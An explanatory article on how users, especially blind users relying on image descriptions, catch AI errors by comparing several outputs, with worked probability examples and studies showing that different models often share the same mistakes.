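# How users catch AI errors by comparing several outputs, and why some errors go unnoticed

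## What redundant AI outputs are and how errors appear in them

People often ask an AI model about things they cannot check themselves, such as a fact they do not know, a document in a language they do not read, or a photograph they cannot see. One solution is to compare redundant outputs, which are two or more AI outputs that cover the same question, image or event. Cross-checking means comparing redundant outputs, or comparing an output with another source such as a pharmacist or a printed manual, to judge whether a claim is true.

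Comparing outputs can help users catch errors only if the outputs sometimes differ. They do, though often for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

### Why one question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should give the same answer every time.

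In practice, the output may still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

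*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect on two small models. With identical prompts at temperature 0, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Different texts can still make the same claims, and at temperature 0 the outputs shared much of their wording.

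Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, looked at final answers instead of wording. The experiment tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, each in four versions, with five attempts per version at temperature 0. Its stability score was (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the answer changed over the five attempts. The average was about 0.87, or roughly two changes for every three sets of five attempts.

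Small changes to the input can also change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text. One such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" Shifting the picture two pixels to the left, a barely visible change, also changed the yes to a no. They ran their models with random sampling switched off, so chance in word choice does not explain the reversals. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%.

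Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years. They ran the models as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Among other things, they measured whether an agent behaves the same way on identical runs and copes with rephrased instructions. They found that reliability had improved much less than ability.

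Finally, different models have different strengths. In *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, asked three services to describe textbook pictures. Gemini Flash was good at naming species and landmarks but sometimes skipped essential details. ChatGPT rarely named a species unless it was obvious or the prompt asked for it. Claude Sonnet tended to add unnecessary background. Repeating a request to the same service mostly produced a reworded version of the first description, so in this small test, asking a different service gave more to compare.

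### How users come to have more than one output

The simplest way to get a second output is to ask again. In *Picture Smart Challenges*, Jones (2024) advises blind users of JAWS, a screen reader (software that reads the contents of a screen aloud), to do this when an image description seems doubtful. They can run the tool again on the same image and compare the results.

Rephrasing a prompt is also an easy way to get a second output. When the DAISY Consortium asked Gemini to "write alt text" for a photo of a toad, the description had the light coming from the left. When it asked Gemini to describe the same photo for a blind person, the new description had the light coming from the right.

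A user can also retake the photo. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) saw 12 blind and low-vision people turn the object or the camera and change the background while using an object-recognition app. A new photo can remove a cause of error, such as glare on a label, that would remain if the user sent the old photo again. Some users open a second app instead. One of the 26 blind and low-vision people studied in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) photographed a room with two apps and could not tell from the results whether an object was a clock or a hat.

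Some products now do this for the user. In JAWS, Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI* shows a short description first and, on request, longer ones from ChatGPT and Claude. The company reports that users valued having two services mainly because it helped them spot invented content. Perplexity's Model Council sends a text question to three models, and a synthesizer model then combines the answers and shows where they agree and differ, according to AiNews' *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

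Redundancy also arises when a system describes one thing at several levels, such as an overview followed by details. Freedom Scientific gives an example with two descriptions of a photo of friends on a beach. The short description mentions six friends, one of them playing a guitar. The long one mentions five people in the foreground and another partly in view, and spends several sentences on their clothes and gestures, but doesn't mention a guitar. Someone who hears both can be fairly confident that there are six people, but can't tell whether one of them is playing a guitar.

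### Fabrication, misreading and omission

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) distinguishes three ways an image description can go wrong.

- Fabrication: the description contains something that is not in the image, such as a family picture in an empty frame.
- Misreading: the thing is there but the description gets it wrong, for example by taking a cleaning product for shampoo, or "6mg" for "8mg".
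- Omission: the description leaves out something important, such as the warning label on a medicine.

All three kinds of error occur in daily use. In *Misfitting With AI*, one participant tried an app in a familiar bar, and it named tequila brands that the bar did not sell. Another had a work document marked "10/01", meaning January 10, and the app turned it into a deadline of October 1. The same person found that the app would read the text beside a checkbox without mentioning the checkbox.

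Fabrications are often plausible, which makes them hard to catch. Jones gives the example of seagulls in a description of an empty beach. So many beach photos in the training data include birds that a model may add them. A second model with similar training data could easily add them too.

Researchers have studied omissions less. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) notes that research on object errors focuses on invented or wrongly described objects rather than missing ones, partly because people mind omissions less. But for a user who cannot see the image, a missing warning may well be the more dangerous mistake.

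### Two descriptions of one medicine bottle

Suppose a blind person photographs a medicine bottle. The label gives the strength as 6 mg and carries a warning about drowsiness. The person gets two descriptions, which might compare in any of these ways:

| Pattern | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A bottle of tablets, 6 mg | A bottle of tablets, 8 mg |
| Shared error | A bottle of tablets, 8 mg | A bottle of tablets, 8 mg |
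| Unique mention | A bottle of tablets, 6 mg, with a warning about drowsiness | A bottle of tablets, 6 mg |
| Shared omission | A bottle of tablets, 6 mg | A bottle of tablets, 6 mg |

Two outputs conflict when their claims cannot both be true. The tablets have one strength, so the user knows without seeing the label that at least one description is wrong. The conflict does not show which one, and both could be wrong, as they would be if the outputs were 8 mg and 9 mg. But the user now has a reason to stop and a precise question to settle by taking a better photo or asking a pharmacist.

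In a shared error, every output the user sees makes the same false claim, so there is no conflict to notice. To the user, this looks exactly like two correct descriptions of an 8 mg bottle. How much the agreement should reassure the user depends on how often the two sources make the same mistake, which the descriptions don't show. Asking one model the same question again can be especially uninformative. Akimitsu found that when an irrelevant passage misled models that have no reasoning mode (a setting in which a model works through a problem before answering), they tended to repeat one wrong answer, whereas reasoning models wavered between answers, which at least gives a user something to notice.

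A standard measure of consistency also fails to distinguish agents that always succeed from agents that always fail. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

A unique mention is a claim that appears in one output and that the others neither support nor contradict. Here the warning is a unique mention, so either the second description has an omission or the first has a fabrication. The user cannot tell which, but now knows that there may be a warning and can ask about it directly. A user who treats the lack of support as evidence against the warning will dismiss a true claim. Flagging a true claim as unreliable is a false alarm, and unique mentions make this error more likely.

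In a shared omission, every output leaves out the same important fact. The two descriptions in the last row agree, and what they say is accurate, but both omit the warning. This is arguably worse for the user than a shared error. The user can check a false "8 mg" against a prescription or their memory of what the doctor said. When a warning is missing, there is no claim to check, so only someone who already expects medicines to carry warnings would think to ask about one.

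Real descriptions mix these patterns. The conflicting pair in the table also leaves out the warning, so a user could work out the correct strength and still not learn about the drowsiness. The same kind of error can also produce different patterns. A misreading in one output usually produces a conflict, while a fabrication or an omission in one output usually produces a unique mention. If every output contains the same mistake, the user sees no difference.

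### Reliance, and why so many studies involve blind users

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, such as the 8 mg reading, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Perceived reliability is how trustworthy a user rates an output, which is separate from its accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured it on a scale from 1 (not reliable at all) to 7. Before their experiment, 15 blind and low-vision participants rated AI image descriptions in general 4.56 on average.

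Lower trust in an AI system is not always an improvement, because seeing several outputs may make people more suspicious of true claims as well as false ones. This would replace some overreliance with underreliance. A study therefore needs to record which claims people accept and reject, as well as ask how much they trust the system.

Blind and low-vision people appear often in this research because they cannot check an AI's output by looking at the image. Many also compare tools already, so researchers can study an existing habit. Other senses help with some objects, but touch will not usually reveal the strength of a pill. Experience with these tools does not solve the problem either. In Hong and Kacorri's task, participants identified on average only about half of the app's errors.

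People can still miss errors when they can see the image being described. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed images with short descriptions to 40 volunteers, who had 15 seconds to find any wrong word. Five people judged each item. For one picture of a boat, all five caught the false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one of five caught the false claim that the boat was made of wood. The median response took 2.3 seconds, which suggests that most of them barely checked.

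### How repeated text answers differ

Most readers of text answers are in the same position as the blind user, because they ask about things they don't know. In September 2023, a research team asked ChatGPT 20 questions from a collection that targets common misconceptions. They asked each question twice, then either rephrased it or asked ChatGPT to confirm its answer. They compared 60 pairs of answers and found five kinds of difference, which they later used to write passages for a reading experiment.

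- Main answer: the answers themselves differ, along with the supporting details. Asked which large country spends the most on international tourism, ChatGPT gave China in one answer and the United States in another.
- Amount of detail: the main answer is the same, but one text has more supporting points.
- Content of detail: the main answer and the number of points are the same, but the points differ. One answer about why Americans drink so much coffee had it as a morning ritual, the other went back to the colonial period.
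- Expansion of detail: both texts make the same points, and one develops them further. Gluten-free products "often lack certain nutrients" in one answer; the other added that they may contain extra sugar and fat.
- Paraphrase: the content is the same and only the wording changes.

The team called all five "inconsistencies", but only a different main answer is a conflict by definition. Differences in the amount, content or expansion of detail mostly produce unique mentions, although two details can contradict each other. Paraphrase, the most common of the five, gives the reader nothing new to test, and if the first answer was false, its paraphrase is a shared error. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result fits the DAISY Consortium's observation with pictures that asking the same system again mostly gets the same content back.

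## What agreement and conflict reveal: calculation and measured model errors

Comparing two outputs catches an error only if the outputs conflict, the user notices the conflict, the user checks the disputed claim, and the check gives the correct answer. In the medicine bottle example, a user who hears both 6 mg and 8 mg could still fail at any of the last three steps.

When an output contains an error, the chance of catching it is the product of four probabilities. Each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and the vertical bar means "given":

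P(catch) = P(conflict) × P(notice | conflict) × P(check | notice) × P(correct result | check)

Because the factors multiply, moderate losses at each step produce a large total loss. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the user catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the errors. If the outputs don't conflict, the user's care at the later steps makes no difference. This section covers only the first factor, which depends on the outputs, and not the other three, which depend on the user.

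### How often an error produces a conflict

Suppose two outputs, A and B, are each wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and each question has four equally likely wrong answers. When A is wrong, B agrees with it only if B gives the same wrong answer. B is wrong with probability 0.1, and its wrong answer matches A's with probability 1/4, so B agrees with 2.5% of A's errors (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025) and conflicts with the other 97.5%.

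Agreement is also strong evidence in this case that the answer is right. Both outputs are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025. They agree on 81.25% of questions, and when they agree, the answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time (0.0025/0.8125), compared with 10% for a single output.

Now suppose the errors overlap, so that when A is wrong, B is also wrong 60% of the time, and when both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. The chance that an error by A produces no conflict rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so only 64% of A's errors produce a conflict.

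The two outputs now share the same error on 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 of questions. Both are wrong, whether or not their errors match, on 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of questions. B is wrong on 0.1 of questions in total, so it is wrong while A is right on 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04. A is right on 0.9 of questions, so both are right on 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86. When the outputs agree, their answer is therefore wrong in 0.036/(0.036 + 0.86), or about 4%, of cases.

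| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| A's errors that produce a conflict | 97.5% | 64% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 4% |
| Questions on which A and B conflict | 19% | 10% |
| Conflicts in which neither output is right | 4% | 23% |

When errors overlap, agreement still lowers the risk from 10% to 4%, but 4% is about 13 times what a user who assumed independence would expect. The last row shows that, with overlapping errors, nearly a quarter of conflicts have no right answer on either side, so choosing the more plausible output is a poor substitute for checking elsewhere.

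The number of possible answers also affects how often mistakes produce a conflict. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so even with independent errors, 10% of A's mistakes would produce no conflict.

These figures assume that both outputs address the same point, but free descriptions often don't. If B mentions the strength of the tablets only half the time, at most half of A's errors about the strength can produce a conflict, however independent the two models are. Omissions need a separate calculation. If each description leaves out the drowsiness warning 30% of the time and the omissions are independent, both leave it out 9% of the time. If B omits it in 80% of the cases where A does, both leave it out 24% of the time.

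### What a third output adds

Adding a third output, C, makes an error more likely to produce a conflict. If errors are independent, the probability that B and C both repeat a wrong answer from A is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. When all three outputs agree, their answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. However, the user has more to check, because the outputs now disagree on 27% of questions instead of 19%.

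When errors overlap, the gain from a third output depends on why they overlap. If C repeats A's error 36% of the time whether or not B does, then 0.36 × 0.36, or 13%, of A's errors produce no conflict. But if B has made the same mistake as A, the question is probably misleading, and C is more likely to make that mistake too. If C repeats an error that A and B share 80% of the time, 29% of A's errors still produce no conflict. A unanimous answer is then wrong a little over 3% of the time, barely better than the 4% for two outputs.

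Adding still more outputs eventually stops helping. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived the error rate that remains when an unlimited number of models vote on a yes-or-no question:

Remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is each model's accuracy, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. The correlation ρ measures how closely the models' underlying leanings match, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For models that are right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of about 5%, so an infinite committee would remove only half of one model's errors.

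A third output also makes a two-to-one majority possible. If errors are independent, the majority in such a split is right about 97% of the time. It is much less reliable when models share errors, because the two that agree may have made the same mistake.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

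When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. One pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

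This measure covers only how often two models' wrong answers match (the second 60% in the calculation above). It leaves out how often the two models are wrong together. Tieman and Markou (2026) combined the two in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, running 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. Of all pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, they measured the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For the overlapping case above, this share would be 0.036/0.14, or 26%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs of models.

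Tieman and Markou then subtracted the matches they would expect given each model's error rate and how likely the other models were to choose each wrong option. They scaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete overlap. They also sorted the pairs by how differently the models wrote, using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in their text. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Picking models that write differently may cut the excess overlap by about half, but doesn't remove it. The score barely varied with how much the answers differed in meaning, at 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

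Comparing the answers of several models does not catch every error. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or nearly 6%.

A majority vote can be wrong even when the models disagree, as a test on Colombian law shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Nearly every time the majority was wrong, someone who could see all 15 answers would have seen a conflict, which a system that shows only the winning answer would hide.

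Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which limit the number of ways to be wrong. Free-text questions allow more wrong answers, so errors have more chances to conflict. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at short-answer questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. That figure excludes questions on which Llama gave that wrong answer only some of the time, but it still suggests that the 36% in the worked example may be too pessimistic for many factual questions with short free-text answers.

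Two models rarely give exactly the same numerical estimate, but both may be far too high or far too low. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Forecasts of 70% and 75% look like two sources in near agreement, but their closeness is little evidence that either is accurate.

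### Whether more capable models share more errors

The available evidence suggests that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how often two models' wrong answers matched, depending on the traits of the pair. On Helm, when both models were wrong, an average pair matched 60% of the time. The regression predicts about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points.

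Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

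A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. In the worked example, the expected agreement is 0.8125 and the observed agreement with overlapping errors is 0.896, which gives a score of 0.45. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a firm choice.

They applied it to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend also held within individual subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it.

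Results for newer models are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, a standard set of such comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

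If A and B both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that B is wrong when A is wrong is e + ρ(1 − e). For the three frontier models, this is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, the figure in the worked example. Because the judges can give only two verdicts, two wrong judges always agree, so about 60% of one model's errors produce no conflict with another model's verdict.

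A weaker model might give a better second opinion because it fails on different questions. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. The table below combines the judges' accuracies and correlations to estimate what a user would see.

| Models | A's errors that produce a conflict | Agreed answers that are wrong | Questions with a conflict | Conflicts in which A is wrong |
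|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both frontier | 40% | 5.1% | 6% | 50% |
| A and B both open-weight | 53% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| A frontier, B open-weight | 55% | 5.5% | 35% | 13% |

The weaker model contradicts 55% of the frontier model's errors, compared with 40% for a second frontier model. But it also contradicts many correct answers, so in about seven of every eight conflicts the frontier model was right. When the weaker model agrees with the frontier model, the answer is no more likely to be correct than when two frontier models agree. Strong models share a larger fraction of their errors than weak models do, but they make far fewer errors, and the answers they agree on are wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for weak models.

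Faulty answer keys could explain some of the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share an error, and these cases make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested this by changing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran that test on the open-weight judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time. For models with an error rate of 8%, a few percent of faulty labels could matter much more.

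PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, is an exception. Three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32 on it, close to the 0.29 of the open-weight judges. Both groups were also 65% accurate there, so the result doesn't contradict a link between accuracy and shared errors.

### Errors from shared training

Different models are trained on much of the same text, so they can reproduce the same misconceptions. Developers also build new models from older ones and often use similar methods in later training. A user who wants independent answers might therefore choose models from different companies.

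Comparing models from different companies helps less than one would expect. Kim and colleagues found that models' wrong answers on HuggingFace matched about 40% of the time on average, and that a shared company or a shared base architecture each added about 7 percentage points. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Li and Hai tested 28 models on fact-checking, mathematics, code and common misconceptions, and found no clear effect of model family after accounting for ability.

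Models from the same family can still distort a vote when they share errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family, on questions about photographs. On 2.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right, which the study attributes to errors shared within families. Voting raised accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.7%, while at least one model was right on 95% of the questions.

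*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from random matching. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, which could be chance. The sample is small, but the shared errors were high-confidence ones, in that both companies' models tended to repeat them when Ding sampled again.

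None of these studies shows that training data causes the overlap. The wording of a question could mislead models that have little training in common. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, by applying it to three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so GRPO alone doesn't explain why frontier models err together.

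### Errors from sampling the same model again

Asking the same model again changes only the random draw, not what the model has learned. Li and Hai had each of their models judge every item three times at temperature 0.7. The typical correlation between two runs of one model was 1.00, with an average of 0.84, compared with about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Taking the majority of three runs lowered the error score by only 0.001.

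Estimation tasks give a similar ranking. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. On three of four question sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. On the fourth, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. A different model is therefore a better source for a second answer, but its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

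A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still often be wrong. Ding analysed runs in which students sampled GPT-4.1 50 times per question. When at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 4.7, with 10 samples per question, the figure was 36%. GPQA questions are very hard, and the error rate would be lower on easy ones. Still, a user who asked twice in these cases would almost always have seen the same answer and might have taken it as confirmation.

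Changing the form of a question reveals more than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the order of the answer options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 56% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Part of the earlier agreement came from an option's position in the list. This gives users a reason to reorder or rephrase a question. But shuffling also lowered accuracy, so some of the new conflicts would involve answers that were right the first time.

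### Errors from a shared input

Two models with nothing in common can still make the same mistake if they receive the same flawed input. If a blurry photo of a medicine label makes a 6 look like an 8, several models may read it as an 8. If the photo cuts off the drowsiness warning, every description will omit it. In both cases, a new photo would help more than another model.

The closest measurement concerns text. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama could use retrieved evidence to decide how real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was right only 83% of the time. The study attributes this mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence,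 which led all three models to make errors on the same questions.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of poor evidence from the effect of habits the models share. Researchers could separate them by giving each model different evidence about the same event and checking whether the overlap shrinks. For photographs, they could send several models a blurred picture of an object, then a sharp one. No one appears to have measured this for blurred photos, so we don't know how much of the overlap in image descriptions comes from the picture.

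### How software uses disagreement to detect errors

Software can compare far more outputs than a person would read. In a widely used method called semantic entropy, introduced by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a program samples about ten answers to one question. It then groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Finally, the program measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

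Entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine fall in one group and one in another, it is 0.33, and an even split between two groups gives 0.69. A high value is a sign that the model may be making up an answer. For example, one model sometimes gave the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D.

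Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It also raised false alarms, for example by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers for the launch date of a television service. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a later method that reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples.

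This test can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. All the samples fall into one group, so the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the model gave the correct answer every time. Farquhar said when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This difference is partly true by definition, since they selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. Their result on model size is more informative. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but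 about as many repeated ones. As models improve, asking again may fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors.

A related weakness of long answers is that once a model has made a false claim, it continues as if the claim were true. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that across four small Qwen models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. The later ones were also almost four times as common. This suggests that a second output is a better check when it comes from a new conversation, because in the old one the model is still working from text that contains the false claim.

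Repeated sampling works well for weaker models, whose errors vary more, but it also withholds many correct answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model gave confident wrong answers to 57.3% of 103 factual questions. When software withheld any answer on which five samples disagreed, that figure fell to 4.9%. However, the system then answered only 28.2% of the questions, and 82.8% of those answers were right. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore fell from 43% to about 23%, which means the software withheld almost half of the correct answers.

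A second model can detect some of the errors that the first one repeats. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one small model's answer to another and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to each word. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions the advantage often disappeared, and the first model's uncertainty sometimes predicted errors better.

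*PROVE* (2026), a system for detecting errors in answers about medical images, also performed better when a different model checked the answers (AUROC 0.82) than when each model checked its own (0.73). The gap depended on the model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 when checking its own answers, while the others scored about 0.65.

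## Experiments on noticing contradictions and trusting sources that agree

Unlike a program that checks every pair of outputs it receives, a person who reads two outputs may miss a conflict between them, or notice it and still believe the wrong one. When the outputs agree, the person has to decide how much to trust the agreement. Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed, using texts by human writers. Newer experiments use AI models as advisers.

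### Contradictions that readers miss

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students short texts and asked them to look for contradictions. Every contradiction was between the last two sentences of a text, and students could reread and take as long as they liked. In a text on politics and the media, students read that voters' preferences fluctuated often, then read in the next sentence why voters' opinions were stable. Students wrote down the numbers of any sentences that contradicted each other, then rated their understanding from 1 (very little) to 4 (very well).

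Half of the students read a single paragraph, and the other half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. In some versions, the last sentence presented the contradictory idea as something the reader already knew ("this stability"), and in others as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Each version had 47 readers.

| Text | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
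|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, idea presented as known | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph, idea presented as new | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs, idea presented as known | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs, idea presented as new | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

Glenberg and colleagues call the combination in the last column the illusion of knowing. In their explanation, readers try to attach each sentence to something earlier in the text. When they read "this stability", they look back to see which stability the writer means and find fluctuations instead. A new conclusion has nothing earlier to match, so they just add it. Extra paragraphs make the illusion worse because they offer more places to attach the sentence without a clash.

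Students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had missed a contradiction. Across the four versions, students rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they caught the contradiction and 68% of the cases where they missed it. In the hardest version, the figures were 89% and 83%. When a text had no contradiction, 17% of the one-paragraph readers and 30% of the three-paragraph readers still reported one.

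The researchers suggest that people assume they understand a text until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1987) describes later experiments that point to another cause, which is that readers probably judge how familiar they are with the general subject instead of what they learned from the text. Their judgments became more accurate after a practice test showed them how much they knew.

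A contradiction is harder to find when one side of it is only implied. In two preliminary studies, Glenberg and colleagues used a 1,600-word text about visual perception in which a late passage contradicted a conclusion that readers had to infer. More than 90% of readers were confident that they had understood the passage. In the second study, the researchers interviewed the readers and found that none had noticed the contradiction. Many probably could not have noticed it, because only about half were confident that they had followed the middle of the text. Likewise, people who ask an AI model about an unfamiliar subject often understand too little to notice a contradiction.

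These rates don't transfer directly to AI outputs. Comparing two long answers is harder than what Glenberg's students did, because the conflicting claims may be paragraphs apart and nobody has told the reader there is a conflict. It is easier to compare "6 mg" with "8 mg" in two short descriptions. But if the chance of noticing a conflict in the earlier four-step calculation drops from 80% to 38%, as in the hardest version here, the share of errors caught falls from 41% to about 20%.

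### What readers do when sources conflict

Suppose one critic calls the latest opera production in Paris a huge success and another calls it a total failure. A reader who hasn't seen it can't tell from the claims alone who is right, but can ask who the critics are. In 2012, Braasch, Rouet and colleagues proposed that conflicting claims regularly prompt readers to consider the sources, an effect they called discrepancy-induced source comprehension. According to *Conflicting but close*, later studies have found evidence that a discrepancy leads readers to remember which source made which claim.

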